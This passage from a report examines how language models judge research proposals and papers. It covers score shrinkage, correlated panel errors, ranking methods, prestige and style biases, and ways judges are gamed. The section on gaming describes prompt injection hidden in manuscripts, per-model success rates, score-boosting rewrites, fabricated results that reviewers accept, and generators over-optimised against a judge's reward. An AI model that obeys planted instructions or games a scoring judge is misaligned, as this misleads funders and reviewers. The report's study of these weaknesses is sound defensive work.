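$$m + b(s - m), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of true values and e is that of the errors. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving instructions to language models, applies this correction to the winner of each round.

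If every score is equally noisy, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged and only corrects how good each idea is expected to be. That still helps a funder decide whether the hundredth idea is worth its cost. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinking also changes the order. Suppose the pool averages 5, a hurried judge gives one idea a 9, and a careful panel gives another a 7. If b is 0.1 for the judge and 0.5 for the panel, the adjusted scores are 5.4 and 6.0, so the panel's idea should rank first. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) states the general rule that choosing the ideas with the highest expected value after this adjustment gives the most total value from a fixed number of choices.

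Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the correction on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and a small set of test questions determined which one looked best. With 16 questions, the winner's lead over the average version was 5.0 percentage points larger than its lead on 600 other questions. Shrinking brought the average estimated lead to within 0.6 points of the true lead. But over whole runs, none of the more cautious selection rules they tried, including one based on shrinkage, beat keeping whichever version scored better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that the best correction depends on whether someone wants to choose well or to know what the choice is worth.

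Language models' scores need a slightly different adjustment because they are often too close together rather than too spread out. Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts true value from the score, which equals r times the standard deviation of true values divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For the UK grant applications, the earlier figures for the largest Gemma model give a slope of roughly 0.26 × 0.82 / 0.29, or 0.7. An application that Gemma scored one point above its own average would be about 0.7 points above the human reviewers' average.

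### Why more copies of a judge help little

A funder could ask several models, or one model several times, and average the scores. If each of k judges has a correlation of r with true value, and their scores have a correlation of c with one another, the correlation between the average score and true value is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}}$$

As k grows, this approaches r/√c. Starting from judges with 60% accuracy, averaging gives:

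| Correlation between judges' scores | 3 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (nearly identical judges) | 60.4% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| 0.6 (judges with many shared errors) | 61.8% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| r², or about 0.095 (independent errors) | 66.3% | 75.4% | 100% |

Leading models seem to be closer to the middle row than to the bottom one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged pairs of chatbot answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies made errors about as similar as those of models from the same company.

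Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges on one benchmark roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time on that benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second benchmark, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

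*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit with nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. It was right 72.0% of the time, while its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

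Combining a model with a person may help more, because their errors are likely to differ. On the UK grant applications, one reviewer's scores had an estimated correlation of 0.49 with settled expert opinion, and Gemma's had 0.39. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of their scores would reach 0.58. Adding a second human reviewer instead would reach 0.62, so the model could provide most of the benefit of a second reviewer despite being less accurate.

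### Turning comparisons into a ranking

If the judge compares ideas in pairs, the funder also has to combine the results into one ranking. The Bradley–Terry model gives each idea a strength θ and assumes that idea A beats idea B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. Each result implies odds of 3 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale, but they change after each comparison and so depend on the order of the comparisons, while Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once.

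Comparing all pairs of 10,000 ideas would take about 50 million comparisons, or 100 million with each pair shown in both orders. An efficient sorting algorithm takes only about n log₂ n comparisons for n ideas, or 133,000 here. Finding only which ideas are in the top 100 can take about 21,000 comparisons on average, since the other 9,900 don't have to be ranked against each other.

These shortcuts assume that the judge's choices are consistent with each other. In a sort, one wrong comparison can permanently put a good idea in the wrong half of the list. Comparing each idea with about 20 others and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results is safer, because later wins can make up for an unlucky loss. This takes 100,000 comparisons. However, more comparisons reduce only the random part of the judge's errors.

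Scoring ideas one at a time would take only 10,000 judgements. On TASTE, the best model was 58% accurate with this method and 60% accurate with pairwise comparison. If that difference is real, scoring ideas one at a time would reduce the gain in the example from 0.8 to 0.7 standard deviations.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 60% and 77% probably overstate how well the judges would do on a real pool, because TASTE used only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. The researchers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.94, so a gap of two points is about twice the average gap between random proposals. A judge with correlation r picks the better of two ideas that are d standard deviations apart with probability

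$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

If the 60% accuracy is measured on pairs that differ by two points, it requires a correlation of only about 0.16, which corresponds to 55% accuracy on random pairs. The chosen 100 ideas would then average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.8.

The same calculation reduces the researchers' 77% to about 64%, which is close to what Baig and colleagues measured. For proposals that answered different questions, agreement with strongly confident researchers was 79% when the proposals' scores differed by at least two points, and 64% when smaller differences counted too. The correction may go slightly too far because it treats one researcher's score as the truth, and a judge's correlation with the settled opinion of many researchers would be somewhat higher.

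The formula also doesn't apply to the 77% that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, because that test dropped ties and required the model to answer correctly with the two ideas in both orders. Both ideas in each pair came from the same paper, so the test didn't measure how well the model ranks ideas with different goals.

The assumption of joint normality may also fail at the top of the ranking, where it matters most. A judge that recognises hopeless ideas but can't tell good ones from excellent ones could have a respectable pairwise accuracy, yet using it to choose ideas would gain much less than the formula predicts. Hu and Tang saw a related problem when a few disastrous rewritten instructions led the normal model to overestimate how much of a winner's lead was real.

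The reference labels are another source of error. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.31 with expert opinion, and expert opinion has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the judge's scores have a correlation of only about 0.15 with true value, unless they contain information about it that expert opinion lacks. Scannell and Bosley warn of the same problem in drug discovery, where a laboratory test can appear successful because it agrees well with the next test in the process, yet do nothing to find drugs that work.

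Finally, ideas differ in how much money, time and supervision they need. TASTE largely avoids this problem, because researchers using its rubric had to assume two people working for four months, each with $15,000 a month for computing. In a mixed pool, the funder should rank ideas by value per unit of the scarcest resource. Suppose one idea is worth 10 and takes five months, while another is worth 6 and takes two. In ten months, a team could finish two projects like the first, worth 20, or five like the second, worth 30. If computing power is plentiful but few people can supervise projects, the funder should divide by hours of supervision instead. This ranking will favour ideas whose needs somebody has underestimated, just as the lowest bid for a contract often comes from the firm that most underestimated the work. The funder should therefore shrink the estimates of these needs towards the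 average too.

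## Systematic biases in the judgements

The calculations above treat a judge's errors as random, so a good idea is as likely to gain from them as to lose. A bias favours or penalises every item of some kind; a judge might, for example, mark down all papers from little-known universities. Averaging more judgements cancels random errors but not a bias, and choosing only the top of a ranking magnifies it.

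Suppose that 1,000 of a funder's 10,000 ideas are unconventional, and that they are just as good as the others. An unbiased judge would put about ten of them in its top 100. If the judge marks each of them down by half a standard deviation of its scores, only about three will make the list. If it marks them down by a full standard deviation, probably none will. Averaging repeated judgements can make this worse. If random noise accounts for half of the variation in scores, removing it brings the scores closer together, so the same half-deviation penalty puts the unconventional ideas below more of the others, and only one or two make the list.

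What matters for a ranking is therefore which kinds of work the judge favours, and whether human reviewers favour them more.

### Preference for model-written text

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords as each of 100 ICLR papers. A DeepSeek reviewer scored the model's paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%, although the model had made up its experimental results. The pattern also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers, so it isn't just models preferring their own writing.

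Human annotators disagreed with the reviewer, preferring the human paper in 57% of comparisons and the model's in 33%. But they saw only the 15 pairs in which the model's paper had the largest lead, where the reviewer was most likely to be wrong. The check therefore doesn't show how often people would disagree with the reviewer across all 100 pairs.

A second experiment tested whether the writing alone affected the scores. The team had a model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. Rewording 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6.

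The largest study of real reviews found much less favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, using vocabulary to estimate how much of each text a model had written. At ICLR, reviewers who used a model gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points more. This apparent favouritism of 0.38 points shrank to about 0.10, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, when the study compared reviews of the same paper. Reviewers who used a model were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more often weak.

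These two results are compatible. Most of the papers in the conference data contained only some model-written text, and people decided the scores. In *LLM-REVal*, models wrote whole papers and reviewed them with no human reviewers. The conference study's comparison of papers of similar quality also included only 333 model-assisted papers, too few to rule out a small preference.

Human reviewers may have the opposite bias, against model-assisted papers. At ICLR, they gave these papers an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. Lower quality, dislike of the style or both could explain the gap. It nearly disappeared among papers that another reviewer had rated 8 or higher, which suggests that quality explains much of it.

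The preference also varies between models. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) mixed 120 fake papers written by models into a set of economics articles. GPT-4o mini rated the fakes about half a point above articles from the 25 top-ranked journals, even though it was the best of four models at recognising them as machine-written. The other three rated the fakes about the same as articles from the lowest-ranked quarter of the journals, or slightly lower. Nearly all the judges rated Claude's fakes above the other fakes.

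Rewriting every proposal in one style, as Si and colleagues did to hide who had written each idea, should remove much of this bias. If models wrote all the proposals, it would also stop the judge from favouring the model with the most appealing prose.

### Well-known authors and institutions

To isolate the effect of author names, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had language models rate the same 330 economics papers under different names. GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher when it carried the name of a leading male economist than when it was anonymous. That was more than the difference between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Its ratings of different papers had a standard deviation of 0.58, so an extra 0.39 points would lift a middling paper above about three quarters of the others. Randomly chosen names made no clear difference.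 Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only one of the four models tested that didn't favour famous authors, but all four favoured papers from MIT and Harvard.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found smaller effects with many more trials. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from a leading scientific journal under 40 invented names and four real universities, and collected 402,500 responses. Changing a paper's listed university from Harvard or Stanford to a little-known public university nearby lowered its quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose by half a percentage point. The papers were all good enough to be published, so few were close enough to rejection for a small penalty to change the decision.

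Human reviewers seem to be more biased than this. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 reviewers to assess a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a Nobel prize is a stronger signal than a university's name, but the gap between 23% and 65% is very large.

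The bias is also easier to correct in a model, because a model has only its training data and the text it receives, whereas a person may recognise an anonymous author from a seminar or a preprint. Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations rather than telling the model to ignore them, since earlier studies found such instructions unreliable.

Removing the names isn't always enough. GPT-4o-mini could name the authors of six of the ten papers, because early versions and news coverage had been in its training data. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer recognised them. A new proposal won't be in the training data, but it may still reveal its authors by citing their earlier work or describing equipment that only one laboratory has. Anonymity also has to apply to everyone, because showing any author's identity reduced the model's recommendations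 to reject by 1.7 percentage points, a larger effect than the choice of university.

A model's written ratings may not show all of its preference for highly ranked institutions. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) compared the ratings that models wrote with the probabilities they assigned to each possible rating. A model might write "6" for both versions of a paper but assign a higher probability to "7" for the version from a famous university. Even where the written ratings looked neutral, the probabilities often favoured highly ranked institutions. A funder that used these probabilities to break ties could therefore introduce a bias that the written ratings didn't show.

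### Length, tone and technical appearance

Newer models are still sensitive to writing style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in different linguistic styles and compared the reviews of each version. GPT-5.5 favoured writing associated with native English speakers by a ratio of 6.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.2. The statistical test counts which version did better but not by how much, so a large ratio could reflect many small differences. Small differences still matter when many proposals have nearly the same score.

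Longer texts don't always score higher. In the economics study, ratings rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. In *LLM-REVal*, the model-written papers were shorter than the human ones and scored higher. Length may partly be a proxy for other things, such as how many experiments a paper reports, so isolating its effect requires a test that changes the length and keeps the content the same.

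Technical appearance also influences human reviewers. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that they gave papers with tables and equations more credit for novelty and contribution. A judge trained on past reviews could learn this preference. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) gives another reason to expect this. A model acting as a reviewer first listed criteria such as rigour, then revised their weights after seeing pairs of papers with higher and lower ratings. The five criteria that lost the most fell from 68% of the weight to 17%, although they made up half of what human reviewers mentioned in their comments. The model found that criteria about a paper's story explained the ratings better.

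A bias against critical work would be especially harmful in alignment research, because much of the field looks for ways systems fail. In *LLM-REVal*, human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more words about risks, bias, attacks or limitations. Model-written papers described such problems in a more positive tone, and those with more of these words tended to score higher. The model reviewer still rejected 5% of the human-written papers after five rounds of revision. Real ICLR reviewers had given these rejected papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one of them.

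This evidence is only a correlation in a small set of papers, and results from Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite. Relative to human reviewers, GPT-5-mini was more generous to papers on the social aspects of machine learning than to papers on reinforcement learning or applications. A better test would be to compare a model's judgements of the same abstract rewritten with a critical framing and with a hopeful one.

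Li, Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed. A proposal that admits a weakness may therefore score lower than one that conceals it. A funder could reduce this bias by requiring every proposal to answer the same questions about its weaknesses.

Few studies test how style affects judgements of research ideas rather than papers. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrites complete ideas in different styles without changing their content and checks whether their scores and rankings change. It also proposes a tool that identifies an idea's stylistic features and warns the judge about them. Reducing every proposal to the same short template before judging would be simpler, but it might remove details that show whether the plan is sound.

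### Order effects and bunched scores

Order effects are the easiest bias to fix, because the user controls the order. If a system always shows a new idea before an established one, a preference for the first item will favour every new idea. Choosing the order at random turns this bias into noise, and takes half as many comparisons as showing every pair in both orders.

When a reviewer's scores bunch together, they are less useful for telling good papers from bad ones. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers without human help, nearly all its scores were 6 or 7, regardless of the paper's quality. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score of 5 or more, the cut-off they used for acceptance. But they took that cut-off from human scores, and the model's scores averaged more than a point higher, so a stricter cut-off would have rejected more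 of the papers.

They also tried leaving out the reference papers that illustrated each score, and telling the model to be a tough evaluator. The last row of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that two randomly chosen papers get the same score.

| Score from GPT-5-mini | No reference papers | With reference papers | Tough evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
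| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Chance of a tie | 53% | 38% | 56% |

Telling the model to be tough lowered its scores but produced slightly more ties. The reference papers helped more because they spread the scores out. Even with them, more than a third of pairs would tie, and if a system broke ties by a second measure, such as the length or confidence of the review, small biases could decide the result.

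How strict a model is also depends on its role. GPT-4o was too generous as a reviewer but too strict as an area chair. When it acted as chair and read the human reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted.

### When models share a bias

Adding different models to a panel cancels only the biases they don't share. The panels described earlier were equivalent to about two independent judges, though they had many more members. The studies above suggest that some shared errors favour particular kinds of work. All four models in the economics study favoured MIT and Harvard, and reviewer models from four companies preferred model-written papers in *LLM-REVal*. Averaging the models' scores would make these preferences more consistent.

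When some models score more generously than others, combining their scores can create a new bias. Llama 3.3, for instance, rated the ICLR 2025 papers more than two points higher on average than GPT-5.4. If a funder gave half of its proposals to each model and combined the scores, nearly all the top places would go to the proposals that Llama had scored. The funder can avoid this by having every model score every proposal, or by ranking each model's proposals separately before combining them.

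When funders rely on the same model, a proposal rejected by one is also more likely to be rejected by the others. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 20% chance of being accepted by each of five funders that decide independently. The chance that at least one funds it is 67%. If all five use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is still 20%. Disagreement between human committees is unfair to individual applicants, but it gives unusual work more than one chance.

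### Unconventional work

A model trained on past literature might underrate an unusual idea because it doesn't resemble earlier successes, as the "la Caixa" Foundation's system seems to have done with one project that later won a grant. It might also overrate an idea that combines fashionable terms in an unfamiliar way but would have little impact. There is some evidence for both biases.

Studies of the first error often use a disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it builds on. In the version used by *Science Utopia?* (2026), the index for a paper is

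$$D = \frac{F - B}{F + B + P}$$

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and P is the number that cite only its references. If those numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. A value near 1 means the paper replaced earlier work, and a value near −1 means it strengthened it.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared an index of how disruptive papers are with the scores the papers had received from human reviewers and from several models. The correlation was negative in every case, so people and models both tended to give more disruptive papers lower scores. On this evidence, replacing human reviewers with models would leave the existing bias against disruptive work in place.

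The low scores may also have been partly deserved. A paper with a few obscure references can get a high index from a handful of citations, and such a paper may be poor. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) lists further criticisms of the index, including that it is unreliable when papers have few citation links and does not capture influence that passes through several generations of papers. A fair test would compare papers that reviewers consider equally sound but that differ in how far they depart from earlier work.

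*Science Utopia?* provides indirect evidence from a simulated research community run by language models. Papers that moved further from their author's recent work were substantially harder to publish. But they were not generally more disruptive, so a penalty for changing topic isn't necessarily a penalty for important work. The simulated authors may also have written worse papers on topics new to them.

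*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) tests for the opposite error. Models read earlier literature and proposed research questions, which judge models and human experts compared with questions based on what human authors went on to study. The judge models rated the model-written questions as highly novel and preferred them to the authors' questions. The experts chose the authors' questions far more often than the judge models did. A question can sound new because its phrasing is new, but an expert may see that it is a small variation or that nobody has asked it because the answer doesn't matter.

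This result may also reflect the preference for model-written text, since models wrote the questions that the judges favoured. People make this error too. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, reviewers at first rated the agent's ideas as more novel than human ideas, but no longer did so once researchers had carried the ideas out.

The two errors can occur together. A model can easily describe what is new about an idea that recombines familiar methods, because the idea uses the vocabulary of published work. If an idea rejects a field's usual assumptions, it may lack the expected baselines and benchmarks, and the model may count their absence as a flaw. A model could therefore give high marks for novelty and still fill its shortlist with conventional projects. No study here tests this explanation directly.

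The most convincing test would use papers that reviewers rejected and that later proved important. *Pre-review to Peer review* comes close. It compares how well human reviewers and models identify hits, meaning papers among the most-cited 1%. But its test set contains only hits that reviewers rated highly, hits that they missed, and highly rated papers that didn't become hits. It leaves out the papers that reviewers correctly rated low. This makes the reviewers look less accurate than they are, and even random guessing could appear to beat them.

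Any retrospective test also has to account for the model's training data, which probably describes a famous paper as important and may mention that a conference once rejected it. Removing the title wouldn't hide a well-known method. Researchers could instead train a judge only on text from before the paper appeared, as Luo and colleagues did with their small neuroscience models, or collect predictions about new papers now and check them in several years.

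*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* cites an analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 in which reviewers' scores were only weakly related to later citations, among both accepted and rejected papers. A model might therefore match human reviewers at recognising influential work and still miss most of it.

A judge that can search the literature should be less likely to overrate ideas that merely sound new, because it can compare them with the closest earlier work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes a judge that marks a claim as unsupported if its search finds no match, with human judgements of a sample used to calibrate the results. This rule helps catch invented facts, but a truly original claim may also have no match, so the judge should treat a lack of precedent differently from a lack of evidence.

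A funder could protect unconventional ideas from being marked down by ranking them separately. In the example of 10,000 ideas, taking the top 1% of the unconventional ideas and the top 1% of the rest would raise the number of unconventional ideas selected from about three to ten. This works only if the judge can still tell good unconventional ideas from bad ones. It also assumes the lower scores were a mistake. If the unconventional ideas were worse on average, the seven or so extra places would go to weaker projects.

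## How authors and idea generators can game the judge

The biases described so far are unintended, but once a judge's scores decide who gets money or computing power, people have a reason to raise those scores without improving the research. An author can hide instructions to the model in a document, or rewrite a proposal so that the same plan scores higher. A developer can select for ideas that the judge scores highly, either by training an idea generator on the scores or by discarding the ideas that score poorly. A defence against one of these methods may not work against the others.

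### Hidden instructions

In June 2025, several preprints on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, turned out to contain hidden text telling language models to review them favourably, according to *Publish to Perish* (2025). *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports similar text in papers at ICML 2025. Such prompt injection works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a model, but many reviewers seem to. Detection software classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

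In response, ICLR decided to treat hidden instructions as misconduct, and ICML threatened in its 2026 call for papers to reject papers containing them without review. ICML also let authors choose whether their reviewers could use models. To enforce this, it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, after about 1% of reviews appeared to break a no-model rule that the reviewers had agreed to.

Some early tests couldn't show whether hidden instructions worked, because the models already rated the papers highly. In *Publish to Perish*, GPT-4o gave two papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without any hidden text. Keuper (2025) found in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* that simple instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without them.

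Li, Xiong and colleagues dealt with this in their 898-paper benchmark by counting only papers that a model had first scored below 8. They then hid one instruction in each paper asking for a positive review. These are results for the ICLR 2025 papers, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Papers first scored below 8 | Share of these raised to 8 or more | Share of all papers raised to 8 or more |
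|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 63% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 26% | 3% |

Measured against all papers, GPT-4o-mini was affected more than the Gemini models. The Gemini models look the most vulnerable in the third column, but they had already given most papers at least an 8. OpenAI's newer models were much harder to manipulate than its older ones, while Gemini 3 Flash was hardly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model isn't always safer.

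A low rate in this test doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. With the same instruction and rating scale, GPT-4o-mini raised the scores of 92% of its low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried different instructions on Gemini 3 Flash, the most effective one worked almost every time.

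Zhu and colleagues show why average effects can mislead when papers are ranked. A general request for a positive review raised GPT-5-mini's average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21. But an instruction aimed at the score itself led GPT-5-mini to give a perfect 10 in 30% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in nearly 57%. GPT-5-mini had never given a 10 without such an instruction, so a paper that got one would go to the top of the ranking. Another instruction led GPT-5-mini to list only one weakness in 30% of reviews, and GPT-4o-mini in up to 81%.

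The reviewer's request may also affect whether hidden instructions work. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes an informal test in which hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

### The same research, presented better

An author can also raise a score without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues gave a model 60 ICLR papers and AI reviews of them, and had it rewrite each paper once for about 25 cents. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the changes. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across three reviewer models, two rewriting models and four sets of instructions. The rewritten papers used more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Some also contained new interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

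To find out which changes matter, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions in 12 ways. Each rewrite strengthened or weakened one aspect of the presentation, with instructions to keep the methods and findings the same. Five AI reviewers then scored all the versions. The average changes in score were:

| Aspect of the presentation | Strengthened | Weakened |
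|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Cautious wording lowered scores for novelty and breadth more than bold wording raised them. Researchers who describe their work modestly could therefore rank lower even if nobody deliberately games the ranking. Fancy prose had almost no effect on scores.

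The gains also depended on which model did the rewriting. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 strengthened all six aspects at once, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

After rewriting, papers with low initial scores tended to score higher, and those with high initial scores tended to score lower. Much of this may be chance, since a model that happened to underrate a paper will probably score it higher the second time even if the paper hasn't changed. An author who can resubmit after every low score can therefore benefit from the judge's inconsistency alone.

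In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's ratings of ICLR papers had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a gain of 0.45 points would be about a third of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would raise an average author's chance of reaching the top 1% from 1% to 2.3%. The advantage would disappear if every author made the same gain, but the proposals would become harder to tell apart. In Baumann's test, rewriting made papers more similar to one another.

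### Convincing papers with no research behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. Three OpenAI models reviewed them, with a cut-off chosen to accept about the same share of real papers as ICLR did (32%). The most successful tactic was to claim extraordinary improvements over the leading competing method. The reviewers accepted 67% of the papers that did this, or 82% with a slightly lower cut-off. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, so a system that learned from their scores might get even more papers accepted.

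The reviewers sometimes noticed problems but didn't act on them. One reviewer, o3, raised integrity concerns about 38% of the papers with extraordinary claims, but still scored a third of the papers it had concerns about high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check for fabrication in a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that at least one reviewer flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval for flagged papers, so that a warning affects the decision.

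An author or idea generator can promise an extraordinary improvement in a proposal, or describe a pilot study that never happened. Asking for records of the pilot study would help. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of automated research systems in which a checker detected problems with 54% accuracy from the paper alone, and 82% when it also had records of the work.

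### How gaming spreads

Liu and colleagues also use game theory to model how authors and reviewers respond to one another. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between quick and careful assessment. If a share y of reviews are quick, an author's payoff is α + βy higher for research designed to get accepted than for exploratory research. If a share x of authors design their research to get accepted, a reviewer's payoff is γ + κx higher for quick assessment than for careful assessment. The coefficient κ is positive if research designed to get accepted adds to reviewers' workload.

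Suppose α is −1 and β is 2. Exploring is then a better strategy than designing for acceptance only if fewer than half of reviews are quick. If reviewers have a similar tipping point, the community can settle into either exploration with careful review or designing for acceptance with quick review. The outcome depends on where the community starts and how fast each group adapts.

The model uses illustrative numbers and doesn't predict what will happen at any real conference. But it gives funders a reason to introduce careful checks early, because a partial reform may fail once most authors write for a superficial judge.

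### Training or filtering against the judge

An idea generator can exploit a judge without anyone trying to cheat. If a developer trains the generator with the judge's score as the reward, and the judge overrates bold claims of novelty, the training rewards those claims as well as real merit, and the generator learns to make more of them. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 drafts can have a similar effect without any training, because the top draft may be the one that the judge overrates most, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Rewording the generator's instructions until its scores improve carries the same risk.

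This problem is familiar from training chatbots, where developers use a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which stronger selection on an imperfect score eventually favours answers that the score overrates.

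The same thing can happen when a funder ranks ideas. Suppose scores for 10,000 ideas follow a bell curve, and gaming adds two standard deviations to the scores of 200 of them. About 55 of the top 100 ideas will be gamed, although gamed ideas make up only 2% of the pool. The next table shows what happens as the funder becomes more selective, assuming the judge with 60% pairwise accuracy from the earlier calculations. Values are in standard deviations above the pool's average.

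| Ideas chosen | Gamed ideas among them | Average value without gaming | Average value if gamed scores still partly reflect merit | Average value if gamed scores don't reflect merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the fourth column, gaming raises the scores of 200 ordinary ideas by the same amount, so the better ones still tend to score higher. The funder still benefits from being more selective, but less than it would without gaming. In the last column, the gamed ideas are average in quality, and their scores depend only on how well they exploit the judge. The funder does worse by being more selective, and its top 10 ideas are barely better than a random choice.

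A gain of two standard deviations is realistic with some methods but not others. A hidden instruction that raises an average GPT-5-mini rating to a 10 gains slightly more than that. The rewrites in Baumann's study gained much less, and if 200 authors each gained a third of a standard deviation, they would take only four or five of the top 100 places. A trained generator's gain would depend on how long it trained and how many of the judge's errors it could find.

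Li, Wang and colleagues had models rewrite papers three times with the same instructions, and the score gains diminished after the second round. Showing the rewriting model an AI review didn't consistently help more than a second rewrite without one. Repeatedly asking a model to improve a text therefore doesn't seem to raise scores without limit. Training could raise them much further, because it changes the generator and can continue for thousands of rounds.

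Two studies described earlier already show signs of this problem. Mule's model learned to earn its formatting reward without giving real reasons, and filtering may partly explain why the ideas from Si's agent seemed less appealing once researchers carried them out.

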